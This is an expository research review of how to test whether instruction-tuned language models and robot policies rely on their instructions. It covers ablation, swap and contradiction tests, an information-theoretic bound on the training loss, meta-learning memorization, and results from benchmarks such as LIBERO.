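# Do language models use their instructions, and does generating weights from the instruction help?

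## What would show that a language model uses its instruction?

Instruction tuning means further training a pretrained language model on many tasks at once, with a plain-language instruction attached to every example. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this to a 137-billion-parameter model, using more than 60 datasets. They wanted a model that could do a task it had not been trained on, given only a description.

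That plan depends on the model using the instruction, and it may not. The task is often clear from the input alone. For example, a question with four lettered options almost certainly calls for a letter as the answer. If this is true throughout training, the model doesn't have to learn to use the instruction. One proposed remedy is to have a second network, called a hypernetwork, turn the instruction into weights for the model that does the task. To judge this remedy, researchers need to distinguish a model that uses its instruction from one that does the task without it, which is harder than it looks.

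### Instructions, tasks and scores

Each example consists of an instruction, an input and a correct output. The one below, slightly reworded, comes from a task that Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, kept for testing; their training examples have the same form:

- Instruction: Decide whether the second statement is the cause or the effect of the first. Answer "cause" or "effect".
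- Input: My body cast a shadow over the grass. The sun was rising.
- Output: cause

The instruction stays the same for every pair of statements in the task, and only the input changes. The model normally receives the instruction and input as one continuous text. Wang and colleagues put the task definition first, usually followed by a couple of worked examples, then a request to complete the next example, then the input.

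Super-NaturalInstructions, also known as Natural Instructions V2, holds 1,616 language tasks of 76 types, with definitions that average 57 words. The other large collection is the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, which Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. It had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets at the time, about a dozen wordings per dataset. A P3 prompt is a short template that wraps around the input, like "If … is true, is it also true that …?". In *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) distinguish such brief prompts from the longer, self-contained instructions that people write for human annotators. Super-NaturalInstructions uses the longer style.

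Both collections are used to test models on unseen tasks, meaning tasks with no examples in training, but how strictly the training and test tasks are separated depends on the split. Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks (119 in English) in 12 categories and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset from its cluster of similar tasks.

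The outputs range from single labels to whole titles, so any metric that covers them all has to be crude. ROUGE is a family of scores for the overlap between a generated text and a reference text. Some versions count shared words or word pairs. ROUGE-L, the version Wang and colleagues use, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Averaged over many tasks, ROUGE-L tracks human judgements closely. It can mislead on a single task such as grammar correction, where a model gets a high score by copying the input unchanged.

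An adapter is a small set of weights added to a pretrained model to change its behaviour. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, so that W becomes W + BA, where B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs some or all of the weights of another network. In *HINT*, Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues (2022) trained a hypernetwork that turns an instruction into adapters and other small modules, so that the model that does the task no longer has to process the instruction again for every input.

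### Why a good score is not enough

A model can draw on the input and on what it has learned about which questions usually accompany which texts, although Wang and colleagues describe the instruction as the only source of information about an unseen task. Suppose a model receives a restaurant review and an instruction to classify its sentiment, and correctly answers "positive". It gets the same score whether it followed the instruction or gave that answer because the reviews in its training data nearly always came with sentiment questions.

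Part of a score can also come from getting the form of the answer right. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) compared a lightly instruction-tuned model with random guessing among the permitted labels. On unseen classification tasks, the model got 43% right and random guessing got 42.6%, against about 13% for the model before tuning. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from learning to reply with a permitted label. Even that may involve the instruction, since the labels often appear in it. But a model that takes "cause" and "effect" from the instruction and then guesses hasn't used the part that specifies what to judge. Because a model can use only part of an instruction, researchers have to specify which part a test covers.

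### Four tests

The simplest test is to remove the instruction from the text given to a finished model. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions, leaving the question and its options in place. If the score drops, the cause could be the missing information or a format that was absent from the model's training. A cleaner test is to train and test a second model without instructions. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) retrained models without the task definitions, but they left in two worked examples per task, which can reveal a good deal about the task. Wei and colleagues trained on bare pairs such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", but had to put instructions back at test time because the model could not otherwise have known which task to do, so the test format was again unfamiliar.

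A baseline that gets no instruction at all shows how well a model can do from the input alone. If it matches the full model, which gets both, those tasks did not require the instruction. The full model may still be using its instruction, since the instruction and the input may point to the same answer and the model could be relying on either.

Another control replaces the instruction with irrelevant text, to test whether any words in its place would help or hurt. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Between the two sentences they placed a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock or, in another condition, nothing. If a model scores as well with that remark as with a real instruction, the instruction's meaning did not improve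 its score on those items.

This is less clearly a fault, since falling back on the obvious task is a reasonable response to a prompt that contains no request. Webson and colleagues gave the same items to people, who mostly still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With one irrelevant remark, about Middle English inflections, people scored 0.79 and the models scored between 0.67 and 0.83.

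A falling score also doesn't prove that a model does what its instruction says. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When they replaced the instructions with random sentences, the policy's success on one set of simulated tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the text clearly affected what it did. But when they named a different object in the same scenes, the policy still went for the old object in 86.5% of trials.

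Contradiction sets the instruction against the model's habits. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, presented each item twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return double the correct number. Their failure rate is a conditional probability:

P(second answer = y | first answer = y)

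where y is the ordinary correct answer. If a model gets 100 questions right and repeats 80 of those answers after an instruction to choose a wrong option, its failure rate is 80%. The condition keeps out questions the model could not answer in the first place, which would otherwise make a weak model look obedient.

A high failure rate is good evidence that the model followed its habit rather than the instruction. A low rate is harder to interpret, because any answer other than the ordinary one counts as compliance. This isn't a problem with two sentiment labels, since the only other label is the requested one. But with four options, a model that guessed at random on the second pass would have a failure rate of only 25%, and in arithmetic any wrong number would count as compliance. The test also requires more than attention to the instruction, because to return double the answer, the model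 has to solve the problem and then double the result.

The instruction-swap test keeps the input fixed and substitutes another valid instruction whose correct output is different. Webson and colleagues chose their sentence pairs with this in mind. In one pair, a passage explains that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The correct answer is no if the instruction asks whether the second follows from the first, but yes if it asks whether the two share many words. Over enough items to rule out luck, the answers show which question the model was answering. People generally answered the question they were asked.

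This is the most direct of the four tests, because an output that changes to match the new instruction cannot have come from the input alone. It works best when the tester scores the result against both the old task and the new one. Jiang and colleagues recorded attempts on both objects, so they could tell a policy that went for the wrong object from one that tried for the right object and failed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) checked the goal conditions of every task in the scene.

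The swap test has limits. The model must be able to do both tasks, or a failure isn't evidence that it ignores instructions. A model can also pass by relying on one keyword. For example, it could learn that "sentiment" calls for "positive" or "negative" and ignore the rest of the instruction. A harder test keeps the words but changes the meaning, such as swapping "Did the first event cause the second?" for "Did the second event cause the first?". Results also apply only to the kind of input tested. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a single robot policy followed swapped instructions when the instruction was the only cue to the task, but ignored them when the layout of the scene predicted the task.

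### Two meanings of "instruction sensitivity"

Papers use "instruction sensitivity" and similar phrases for different things, and whether a high value is good depends on the definition. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) measures a model's score with several paraphrases of one instruction and defines instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of those scores, so a low value is good. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), "sensitivity to instructions" is the shift in a model's attention over a sentence when a request such as "translate this" precedes it, compared with the shift that five random words produce. A high value on this measure is a sign that the model registers instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina use the term loosely for any difference in behaviour caused by changing the instruction line.

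*Instruction reliance* is how much the output changes as it should when the instruction's meaning changes. *Wording sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the instruction's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The hypothetical models below all receive the same input, the French review "Ce film est magnifique."

| Model | "Is this review positive or negative?" | "Give the review's sentiment: positive or negative." | "Which language is this review in?" | Instruction reliance | Wording sensitivity |
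|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | positive | positive | low | low |
| B | positive | positive | French | high | low |
| C | positive | negative | negative | low | high |
| D | positive | negative | French | high | high |

Model B is preferable, but a paraphrase test alone cannot distinguish it from Model A. If A behaved this way on every input, its score would not vary between paraphrases, and it would be perfectly robust on Choi's measure. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) describes this happening on an earlier robot benchmark, where neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions lowered success rates because the policy carried out the same memorised movement regardless.

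Real models may behave like Model C. Watts and Cui found that π0.5 turned on a stove in every trial after "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of trials after "switch on the hot plate". In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 persisted with the wrong object. The two teams used different scenes, but their results together suggest that one kind of policy can be sensitive to wording and still unresponsive to meaning. Wording can also affect results for text models. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reports that measured compliance with a checkable requirement, such as an exact count, can change when the original phrasing is replaced with an equivalent one.

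A paraphrase test works only if the paraphrases keep the instruction's meaning. Watts and Cui excluded eight of their 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 because a vaguer noun could have referred to more than one object in the scene. When a paraphrase changes the meaning in this way, a change in behaviour may be correct.

### Encoding an instruction and acting on it

All four tests look at outputs. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them. Jiang and colleagues used this method on their robot policies and accurately recovered which object the current instruction named, even though the policies mostly reached for the other one. The new instruction also changed the movements the researchers decoded from the policies' intermediate layers. So the policies represented the information, and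 it had some effect, but it did not determine which object the robot picked up.

This is why a successful probe is weak evidence that a model relies on its instruction. It shows that the information is available, which rules out one explanation of a failed swap test, that the instruction never registered. Only a change in the output can show whether the output depends on that information. The attention measure in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* has the same limit, since a model's attention can shift after a request to translate even if the model doesn't translate. The same is true of the weights a hypernetwork generates, which may differ from one instruction to the next while the main model's answers stay the same.

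## Why can a model lower its training loss without reading the instruction?

During instruction tuning, a model's loss depends only on how much probability it gives to the correct output. Deb, Zheng and Awadallah (2022) argued in *Boosting Natural Language Generation from Instructions with Meta-Learning* that standard training therefore does not enforce the use of instructions, so a model can minimise its loss by ignoring the instruction and attending to the input and output texts. They made the point briefly, as a reason to try a hypernetwork on Super-NaturalInstructions, and did not derive it. Whether it holds depends on the training data, in a way that can be worked out with basic information theory.

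### The most that an instruction can save

We treat each training example as a random draw of an input X, an instruction I and a correct output Y. The loss on one example is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to Y. The loss is zero when q is 1 and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when q is ½. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Some loss is unavoidable when several outputs would be acceptable. The lowest average loss any model can reach is H(Y | X, I), the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows both the input and the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction can at best reach H(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the input. The difference is the most that reading the instruction can save:

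I(Y; I | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, I)

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the instruction gives about the output once the input is known. (The first I stands for information, the second for the instruction.) Deb and colleagues' claim holds exactly when this quantity is zero. When it is above zero, the lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring the instruction is higher than the minimum by that amount.

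Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity also equals

I(Y; I | X) = H(I | X) − H(I | X, Y)

H(I | X) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen only the input. H(I | X, Y) is what remains of that uncertainty after they see the correct output as well. It can't be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit:

I(Y; I | X) ≤ H(I | X)

If the input nearly determines the instruction, reading the instruction can barely lower the training loss. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derive the same inequality for robots, with the camera image as the input.

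The limit can be far above the real saving. P3 has about a dozen wordings per dataset, so even when an input makes the dataset obvious, the exact wording could still be uncertain by as much as ln 12, or 2.5 nats. If all the wordings call for the same output, knowing which one was used doesn't lower the loss, and the uncertainty about the task gives a tighter limit. Different tasks can also share an answer, as "Is this review positive?" and "Would the reviewer go back?" usually do.

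Even when the inputs reveal nothing about the task, identifying one of the 1,616 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions takes at most ln 1,616 ≈ 7.4 nats, or just under 11 bits. A model could therefore get the whole reduction in training loss that the instructions offer by treating each definition as a label that distinguishes its task from the others in training. It would be using its instructions without having learned what most of the words in them ask for. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a version of this in robots, where the instruction selects a familiar movement.

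### What a few ambiguous inputs are worth

Suppose a fraction p of inputs appears equally often with two instructions that have different correct answers. For example, a French review might appear half the time with "Is this positive or negative?" (answer: "positive") and half the time with "Which language is this?" (answer: "French"). For all other inputs, the model can infer the task from the input alone. The input and instruction together always determine the answer.

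A model that reads the instruction can reach zero loss. Without reading it, a model can still reach zero loss on inputs that reveal their task, but on ambiguous inputs the best it can do is give each answer a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2. Its lowest average loss is therefore p × ln 2, where p is the fraction of inputs that are ambiguous.

| Share of ambiguous inputs (p) | Extra loss from ignoring the instruction, in nats per example | Accuracy without the instruction |
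|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.014 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 75% |

If 2% of inputs are ambiguous, a model that never reads its instructions would score 99% on a test set with the same mix. An instruction-swap test on the ambiguous inputs would reveal the problem.

One of the two instructions may be more common than the other. If it accompanies an ambiguous input nine times out of ten, ignoring the instruction adds 0.33 nats of loss on that input instead of 0.69, because guessing the more common task is usually right. At p = 2%, the average added loss then falls to 0.0065 nats.

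Even when the average improvement from reading the instruction is small, a model that ignores it still has a substantial loss on each ambiguous example. With enough of these examples, a model may well learn to read the instruction. The calculation gives the size of the possible improvement but not how quickly training would achieve it.

### Why the instruction matters most at the start of the answer

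Language models produce their output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The saving from the instruction splits up in the same way, by the chain rule for mutual information:

I(Y; I | X) = I(Y₁; I | X) + I(Y₂; I | X, Y₁) + I(Y₃; I | X, Y₁, Y₂) + …

Each term measures how much the instruction helps predict one token when the model already has the input and all the earlier tokens. Training uses teacher forcing, which means those earlier tokens come from the correct answer rather than the model's own output. The start of the correct answer can therefore be a clue to the task.

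A model might be trained on English news articles, with half the instructions asking for a French translation and half for an English summary. If the first token of the correct answer is "Le", the task is translation, and the model can predict the rest from the article and the French text so far. Ignoring the instruction therefore adds about ln 2 nats to the loss on the first token and almost nothing after that. Over a 50-token answer, this averages about 0.014 nats per token, even though the article alone never determines the task.

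If a model starts summarising when the instruction is to translate, the mistake adds to the training loss on only one token. When the model is in use, the same mistake makes the whole answer wrong, because the model has to continue from its own first token.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) isolates this problem in a path-finding task. The model sees a list of connections describing several paths that lead out from a central point, and has to write out the path that reaches a given goal. After the first step, each point on the path has only one onward connection, so the model can look up the next point without considering the goal. Only the first step requires knowing which path is the right one. Two architectures failed to learn the task, even for new graphs of the same kind as those in training. This shows that a model can learn nearly every token of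 an answer while failing on the one that determines the rest. It does not imply that language models will miss their instructions, because working out the first step is harder than noticing the word "translate".

Measurements on ordinary text partly support the token argument. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) compared the log-probability of each response token with and without the instruction, using Alpaca-GPT-4, a collection of instructions and responses. The instruction changed the log-probability by at most 0.01 for about 22% of tokens when GPT-2 scored them, and for around 28% with two newer models. For example, once "famous scientist" and "Albert" have appeared in the response, "Einstein" is easy to predict whatever the question was. But for most tokens the log-probability changed by more than 0.01. This is unsurprising because *T-SHIRT* treats the whole prompt as the instruction,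 and prompts in this dataset often contain the subject matter as well as the task.

Their measure refines an earlier one from *From Quantity to Quality* (2023), which divides the difficulty of predicting a response with the instruction by the difficulty of predicting it without. A ratio just below 1 means that the instruction barely helps. Researchers choose training examples with high ratios that are still below 1, on the theory that these examples are harder and so teach the model more. This could be a drawback, because it favours examples on which a model gains little from reading the instruction.

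Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how a prompt's effect changes with token position. They had a model write short poems about animals, then recomputed each token's probability with the prompt replaced by a request to rate the poem. On their fitted curve, the average change in a token's probability falls from about 0.04 at the tenth token to 0.02 at the hundredth. So the prompt's influence fades gradually, and in two of the five models they tested, it did not fall to the level caused by merely rephrasing the prompt.

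The prompt's influence may also fade because the prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. Xiang (2026) proposes this explanation in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. In trained models, the difference was only about a fifth to a quarter as large at a point ten times further into the text. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt improved instruction following, although it also made the models echo the instruction. If the instruction had already become redundant, more attention to it should not have helped.

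### When the saving is zero

Suppose every restaurant review in training comes with a question about sentiment and every news article with a request for a title. One model could learn to follow the instruction, while another could ignore it and learn to give sentiments for reviews and titles for articles. Both would produce the same outputs on every training example, so they would have the same loss. They would differ only on combinations that never occur in training, such as a review with a request for a title.

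These two models have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on what the model learned in pretraining, how its architecture handles the instruction, and which solution the optimiser reaches. The mathematics shows that a model can ignore its instruction without raising its loss, but it doesn't show that a model will do so.

The inequality describes the training data, and when a scene determines its instruction, a model that follows instructions fits those data just as well as one that doesn't. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *LangForce*. They start from the same inequality and conclude that the lack of information in such scenes ends up "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between action and instruction beyond what the scene already provides.

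Pretraining can be enough to make a model follow instructions even when fine-tuning gives it no reason to read them. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tunes language models on responses alone. Reading instructions could not have reduced the loss in that training, yet the resulting models followed them. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to study how much of this ability comes from pretraining. Neither experiment quite matches the situation above, because training on responses alone also gives the model no input from which to learn a habit that competes with reading instructions.

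Xu and colleagues argue that training from a random start favours the solution that ignores the instruction, because that solution is simpler. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the inequality. It is also less convincing for a pretrained language model, which already responds to requests and might have to change more to stop doing so. The starting point did matter in their robot experiments, where training the movement network on scenes alone before introducing instructions raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%. Sending the instruction through a hypernetwork can also influence which solution a model learns, but it does not change the bound, which depends only on the data.

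### The same problem in meta-learning

Researchers had already encountered this problem in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks to become good at learning new ones. Each task has its own training data, perhaps one labelled image per class, and some test inputs. One method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), learns starting weights that a few steps of gradient descent on a task's data can adapt to that task. Another, the conditional neural process, condenses the task's data into a vector and passes that vector to the network that makes the predictions.

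*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Mingzhang Yin et al., 2019) explains how such models come to ignore the task's data. In one example, each task concerns a single object, and the model must predict how far the object in an image is rotated from a reference orientation. It can infer that orientation from the task's other images, which are labelled with their angles. But because there are only 50 training objects, the model can learn to recognise each one and memorise its reference orientation, so it doesn't need the other images. For a new object, it has no memorised orientation and hasn't learned to infer one.

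To keep a model from ignoring the task's data, researchers usually make the tasks *mutually exclusive*, so that no single function from inputs to outputs can solve them all. In image classification, they shuffle the labels for each task, so the same character might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next. With 20 shuffled labels, the image alone leaves ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of uncertainty about the label, and only the task's data can remove it. If the labels were fixed, the model could predict them from the image alone, and the task's data would not reduce the uncertainty any further.

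Label shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task and their medical history is the task's data. Nobody can assign prescriptions to symptoms at random. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) adds that it does not work for regression, where the output is a quantity.

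Yin and colleagues define *complete memorization* as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the model's prediction, D is the task's data, x is the test input and θ is the set of weights learned across tasks. In words, once the input and the weights are fixed, changing the task's data does not change the prediction. Because the formula uses the prediction and not the correct output, it describes what the model does. The corresponding quantity for the correct output, I(y; D | x), describes what the task requires. Memorization becomes harmful when the second quantity is much larger than the first, as it is for a new object.

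Their remedy is a penalty on information. Directly maximising the prediction's dependence on D would require an intractable average over possible datasets, so they restrict the information that can reach the prediction by other routes. In the version they recommend, the network's weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution q(θ), whose means and variances the network learns. Training then minimises

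prediction loss + β × KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(θ) has moved from r(θ), a fixed standard Gaussian, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. To store a precise fact, the network has to make some weights precise, which moves q(θ) away from r(θ) and raises the penalty. Memorising 50 reference orientations should therefore raise the penalty more than learning one general way to infer an orientation from examples. The penalty leaves out the weights that adapt to the task's data, so information they take from that data is not penalised.

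An alternative version limited the information in the network's activations, but it sometimes failed. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network computed the answer before the limited activations and passed only the answer through them, which takes very few bits.

The test of the weight penalty used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each training character had a permanent label from 1 to 20, which deliberately removed the mutual exclusivity, and each task supplied one labelled example per character. Ordinary MAML classified 99.2% of the training images correctly before adapting to the task's data. On new characters, its accuracy was only 7.8% even after adapting, compared with 5% for random guessing. With the penalty, accuracy on the training images before adaptation was 5.0%, equal to chance, and accuracy on new characters after adaptation rose to 83.3%.

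Whether a model memorises or adapts can depend on optimisation. On the orientation task, Yin and colleagues found that training could produce either kind of solution, depending partly on random variation between runs. The memorising solutions had the lower training error. This is consistent with the calculation above, which compares the best possible models. A real network that estimates an orientation from 15 images will probably make small errors that a network with a memorised orientation avoids. A real model can therefore reach a lower training loss by ignoring the extra information, even when using it would not raise an ideal model's loss.

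Later researchers tried other solutions. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) alters the data so that the input no longer determines the output, and the model has to recover the missing information from the task's examples. Pan and colleagues reward a model for making its task-specific weights differ between tasks, and report accuracy gains of about 36% on Omniglot. Different weights don't guarantee different answers, though, so the reward encourages adaptation only indirectly. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add noise to the gradient, hoping to divert training from the memorising solution to another one.

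### How far the comparison applies to instructions

An instruction plays the same role as a task's data in meta-learning. It specifies which task to perform, and the model can do without it if the input already reveals the task. The same bound applies to both. Instruction-tuning tasks are mutually exclusive to the extent that the same inputs appear with different instructions and need different outputs. In the French review example, p measured this extent.

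Pretraining is one important difference between language models and Yin and colleagues' models, which had to learn from the training tasks alone to use each task's data. A language model has already been trained on many requests followed by suitable responses, so it may keep using its instruction in cases where a meta-learner would never have learned to use the task's data.

A meta-learner that ignores its data fails visibly on new tasks, because the orientation it memorised for one chair doesn't help with an unfamiliar aeroplane. But a language model that ignores its instruction can often still guess what to do on an unseen task, for example when the input is a multiple-choice question. Good scores on unseen tasks are therefore weaker evidence that a language model relies on its instruction than good scores on new characters are that a meta-learner adapts.

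The weight penalty is also hard to apply to a pretrained model. It pulls weights towards a standard Gaussian, but a pretrained model's weights contain the vocabulary, grammar and facts it needs for every task. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from inferring the task from the input could remove much of that knowledge too.

Mutual exclusivity should be easier to achieve with text, however. An image of a chair has one correct angle relative to its reference orientation, and the answer changes only if the reference does. A restaurant review can come with a request to rate it, translate it, summarise it or name the dishes it mentions. These are all sensible tasks with different correct outputs, so there is no need to invent arbitrary labels.

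## Is the instruction ignored when the input already reveals the task?

The cleanest controlled evidence comes from robots rather than text-only language models. In a vision-language-action policy such as π0.5, the camera's view of the scene takes the place of the input text. Researchers can set up scenes that allow either one sensible task or several, and count how often the robot does the task it was instructed to do.

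### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained two versions of a policy built on Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one as usual and the other with every instruction masked, as a no-instruction baseline.

They first compared the policy with and without instructions on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. It succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them, but the gap varied widely between tasks. Without instructions, the policy was better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) but much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). There were only 50 trials per task, but the second gap is too large to be due to chance.

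The second comparison used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. One policy learned all four suites together.

| LIBERO suite | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three suites, each scene is used for only one task. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer are used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or putting it on the stove. A policy that chose at random among the ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the instruction-free policy's success rate.

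The ordinary policy scored 97.4% on Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, so it learned to use its instructions there. It did so even though it was trained on the same mixture of suites, three of which gave it little reason to use instructions. The comparison doesn't show whether it also used them on those three suites.

For the third comparison, Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and one without on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot demonstrations. The training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without them. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training footage, the policy trained with instructions had a 55.2% success rate, while the one trained without them had close to 0%.

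The results show that a policy can fit its training scenes fairly well from images alone and then fail in new ones. Lian and colleagues describe the two losses as comparable and treat the image-only policy's near-zero success as their key evidence that ordinary training produces a "vision shortcut". But the image-only policy's loss of 0.13 is over 60% higher than the ordinary policy's 0.08, and the ordinary policy did not fail in the new scenes. It had evidently learned something from the instructions.

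### A training objective that rewards use of the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, starts from a ratio. With X for the scene, I for the instruction and Y for the movement, it is

ln [p(Y | X, I) / p(Y | X)] = ln p(I | X, Y) − ln p(I | X)

The left side measures how much more likely the movement becomes once the instruction is known. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right side, which measures how much the movement helps someone guess the instruction. The average of either side over the data is the conditional mutual information I(Y; I | X).

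Suppose a scene makes the instructions "open the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" equally likely. If the robot reaches for the drawer handle, the probability of the first instruction rises from ½ to nearly 1, so the log ratio is about ln 2, or 0.69. If the scene had already revealed the instruction, the log ratio would be zero whatever the robot did.

The method estimates the two sides of this comparison with a single model:

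1. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the model. Only the internal states of these tokens reach the component that generates movements.
2. The model reads from left to right, so each token can draw only on what precedes it. In the order image, added tokens, instruction, the added tokens have access to the image alone, and the movement component learns what robots usually do in such a scene.
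3. In the order image, instruction, added tokens, they have access to both. This ordering gives the policy that the robot runs.
4. In the first ordering, the instruction comes last, so the model can also predict its words from the image and the added tokens. Training rewards the model for giving the instruction a higher probability than the image alone would.

The total loss is 0.7 times the movement loss with the instruction, plus 0.3 times the movement loss without the instruction, minus 0.1 times the ratio. Lian and colleagues prevent the movement loss without the instruction from changing the vision-language model, so that the model doesn't learn the shortcut from it.

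LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Success was 57.5% with the added tokens alone and 61.3% with the two orderings but without the ratio, so the ratio accounts for about half of the gain.

It is less clear why the ratio helped. In the first ordering, the added tokens have access only to the image, so they can only contain information about the instruction that the image already reveals. Training also holds the second term of the ratio constant during each update. As published, this part of the loss therefore rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image, which is not what the derivation calls for. When Lian and colleagues added a plain version of that prediction task to the ordinary policy, success rose only to 56.9%.

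Higher success on SimplerEnv could also come from either better use of instructions or better grasping. A test on a real arm separates these better, because the demonstrations for four different vegetables shared one scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71, but these counts don't show whether a failure involved picking up the wrong vegetable or dropping the right one. Lian and colleagues regard ambiguous training scenes as the more fundamental solution, and their LIBERO Goal result supports this view, since ordinary training reached 97.4% on such scenes.

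### Removing the instruction from finished policies

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) took policies that had already been trained with instructions, replaced the correct instruction with an empty one, and measured success on the original task.

| Policy | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty |
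|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

Without an instruction, all four policies with results on both suites did far better on the suite where the scene suggested the task than on the other. The Goal results agree with Lian and colleagues' baseline, although the two teams removed the instruction at different stages.

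The Object results range from 96% to 0%. The OpenVLA-OFT figures with an empty instruction come from 50 episodes each. Those for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 each, but all 50 episodes of a task started from the same layout, so they are less varied than 500 episodes with different layouts would be.

A policy trained on images alone can reach 99.6% on Object, so missing information can't explain SmolVLA's complete failure there. A likelier cause is that its training included no empty instructions. It also failed in all 12 episodes with empty, one-token or irrelevant prompts, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. Another SmolVLA model, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, had an 82% success rate on easy tasks with an empty prompt, against 85% with the correct one. Models with the same architecture can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on having an instruction.

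Grant and colleagues' results support the claim that the instruction matters more when the scene is ambiguous, but not their stronger conclusion that policies use it only when the goal isn't clear from the scene. On Object, π0.5's success rate fell by about two-thirds without the instruction, even though each scene had only one task.

Grant and colleagues also changed the instruction's meaning. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of episodes, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction, a difference of three successes in 30 episodes. Negation is a harsh test for a robot trained only on demonstrations of completed tasks, because none of them shows what to do instead. When they put the wrong object in the instruction, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60–90% of Object episodes but only 4–10% of Goal episodes.

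The policies' internal activations did contain information about the prompt. Grant and colleagues report that a linear probe recovers the prompt category, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy in every language-capable model. Their detailed results give this accuracy only for π0.5, at 99.3%. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, the probes identified the task, which the image could also reveal. An empty prompt is easy to tell from a full one, so even the π0.5 result is weak evidence about whether the policy represents what the instruction means.

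Grant and colleagues ran a more informative experiment by intervening on π0.5's activations. When they replaced the instruction in Goal scenes with filler words of the same length, the policy completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they also inserted the activations that the real instruction had produced, it succeeded in 137, close to the 139 it achieved with the instruction itself. In these ambiguous scenes, the policy's internal representation of the instruction determined which task it did.

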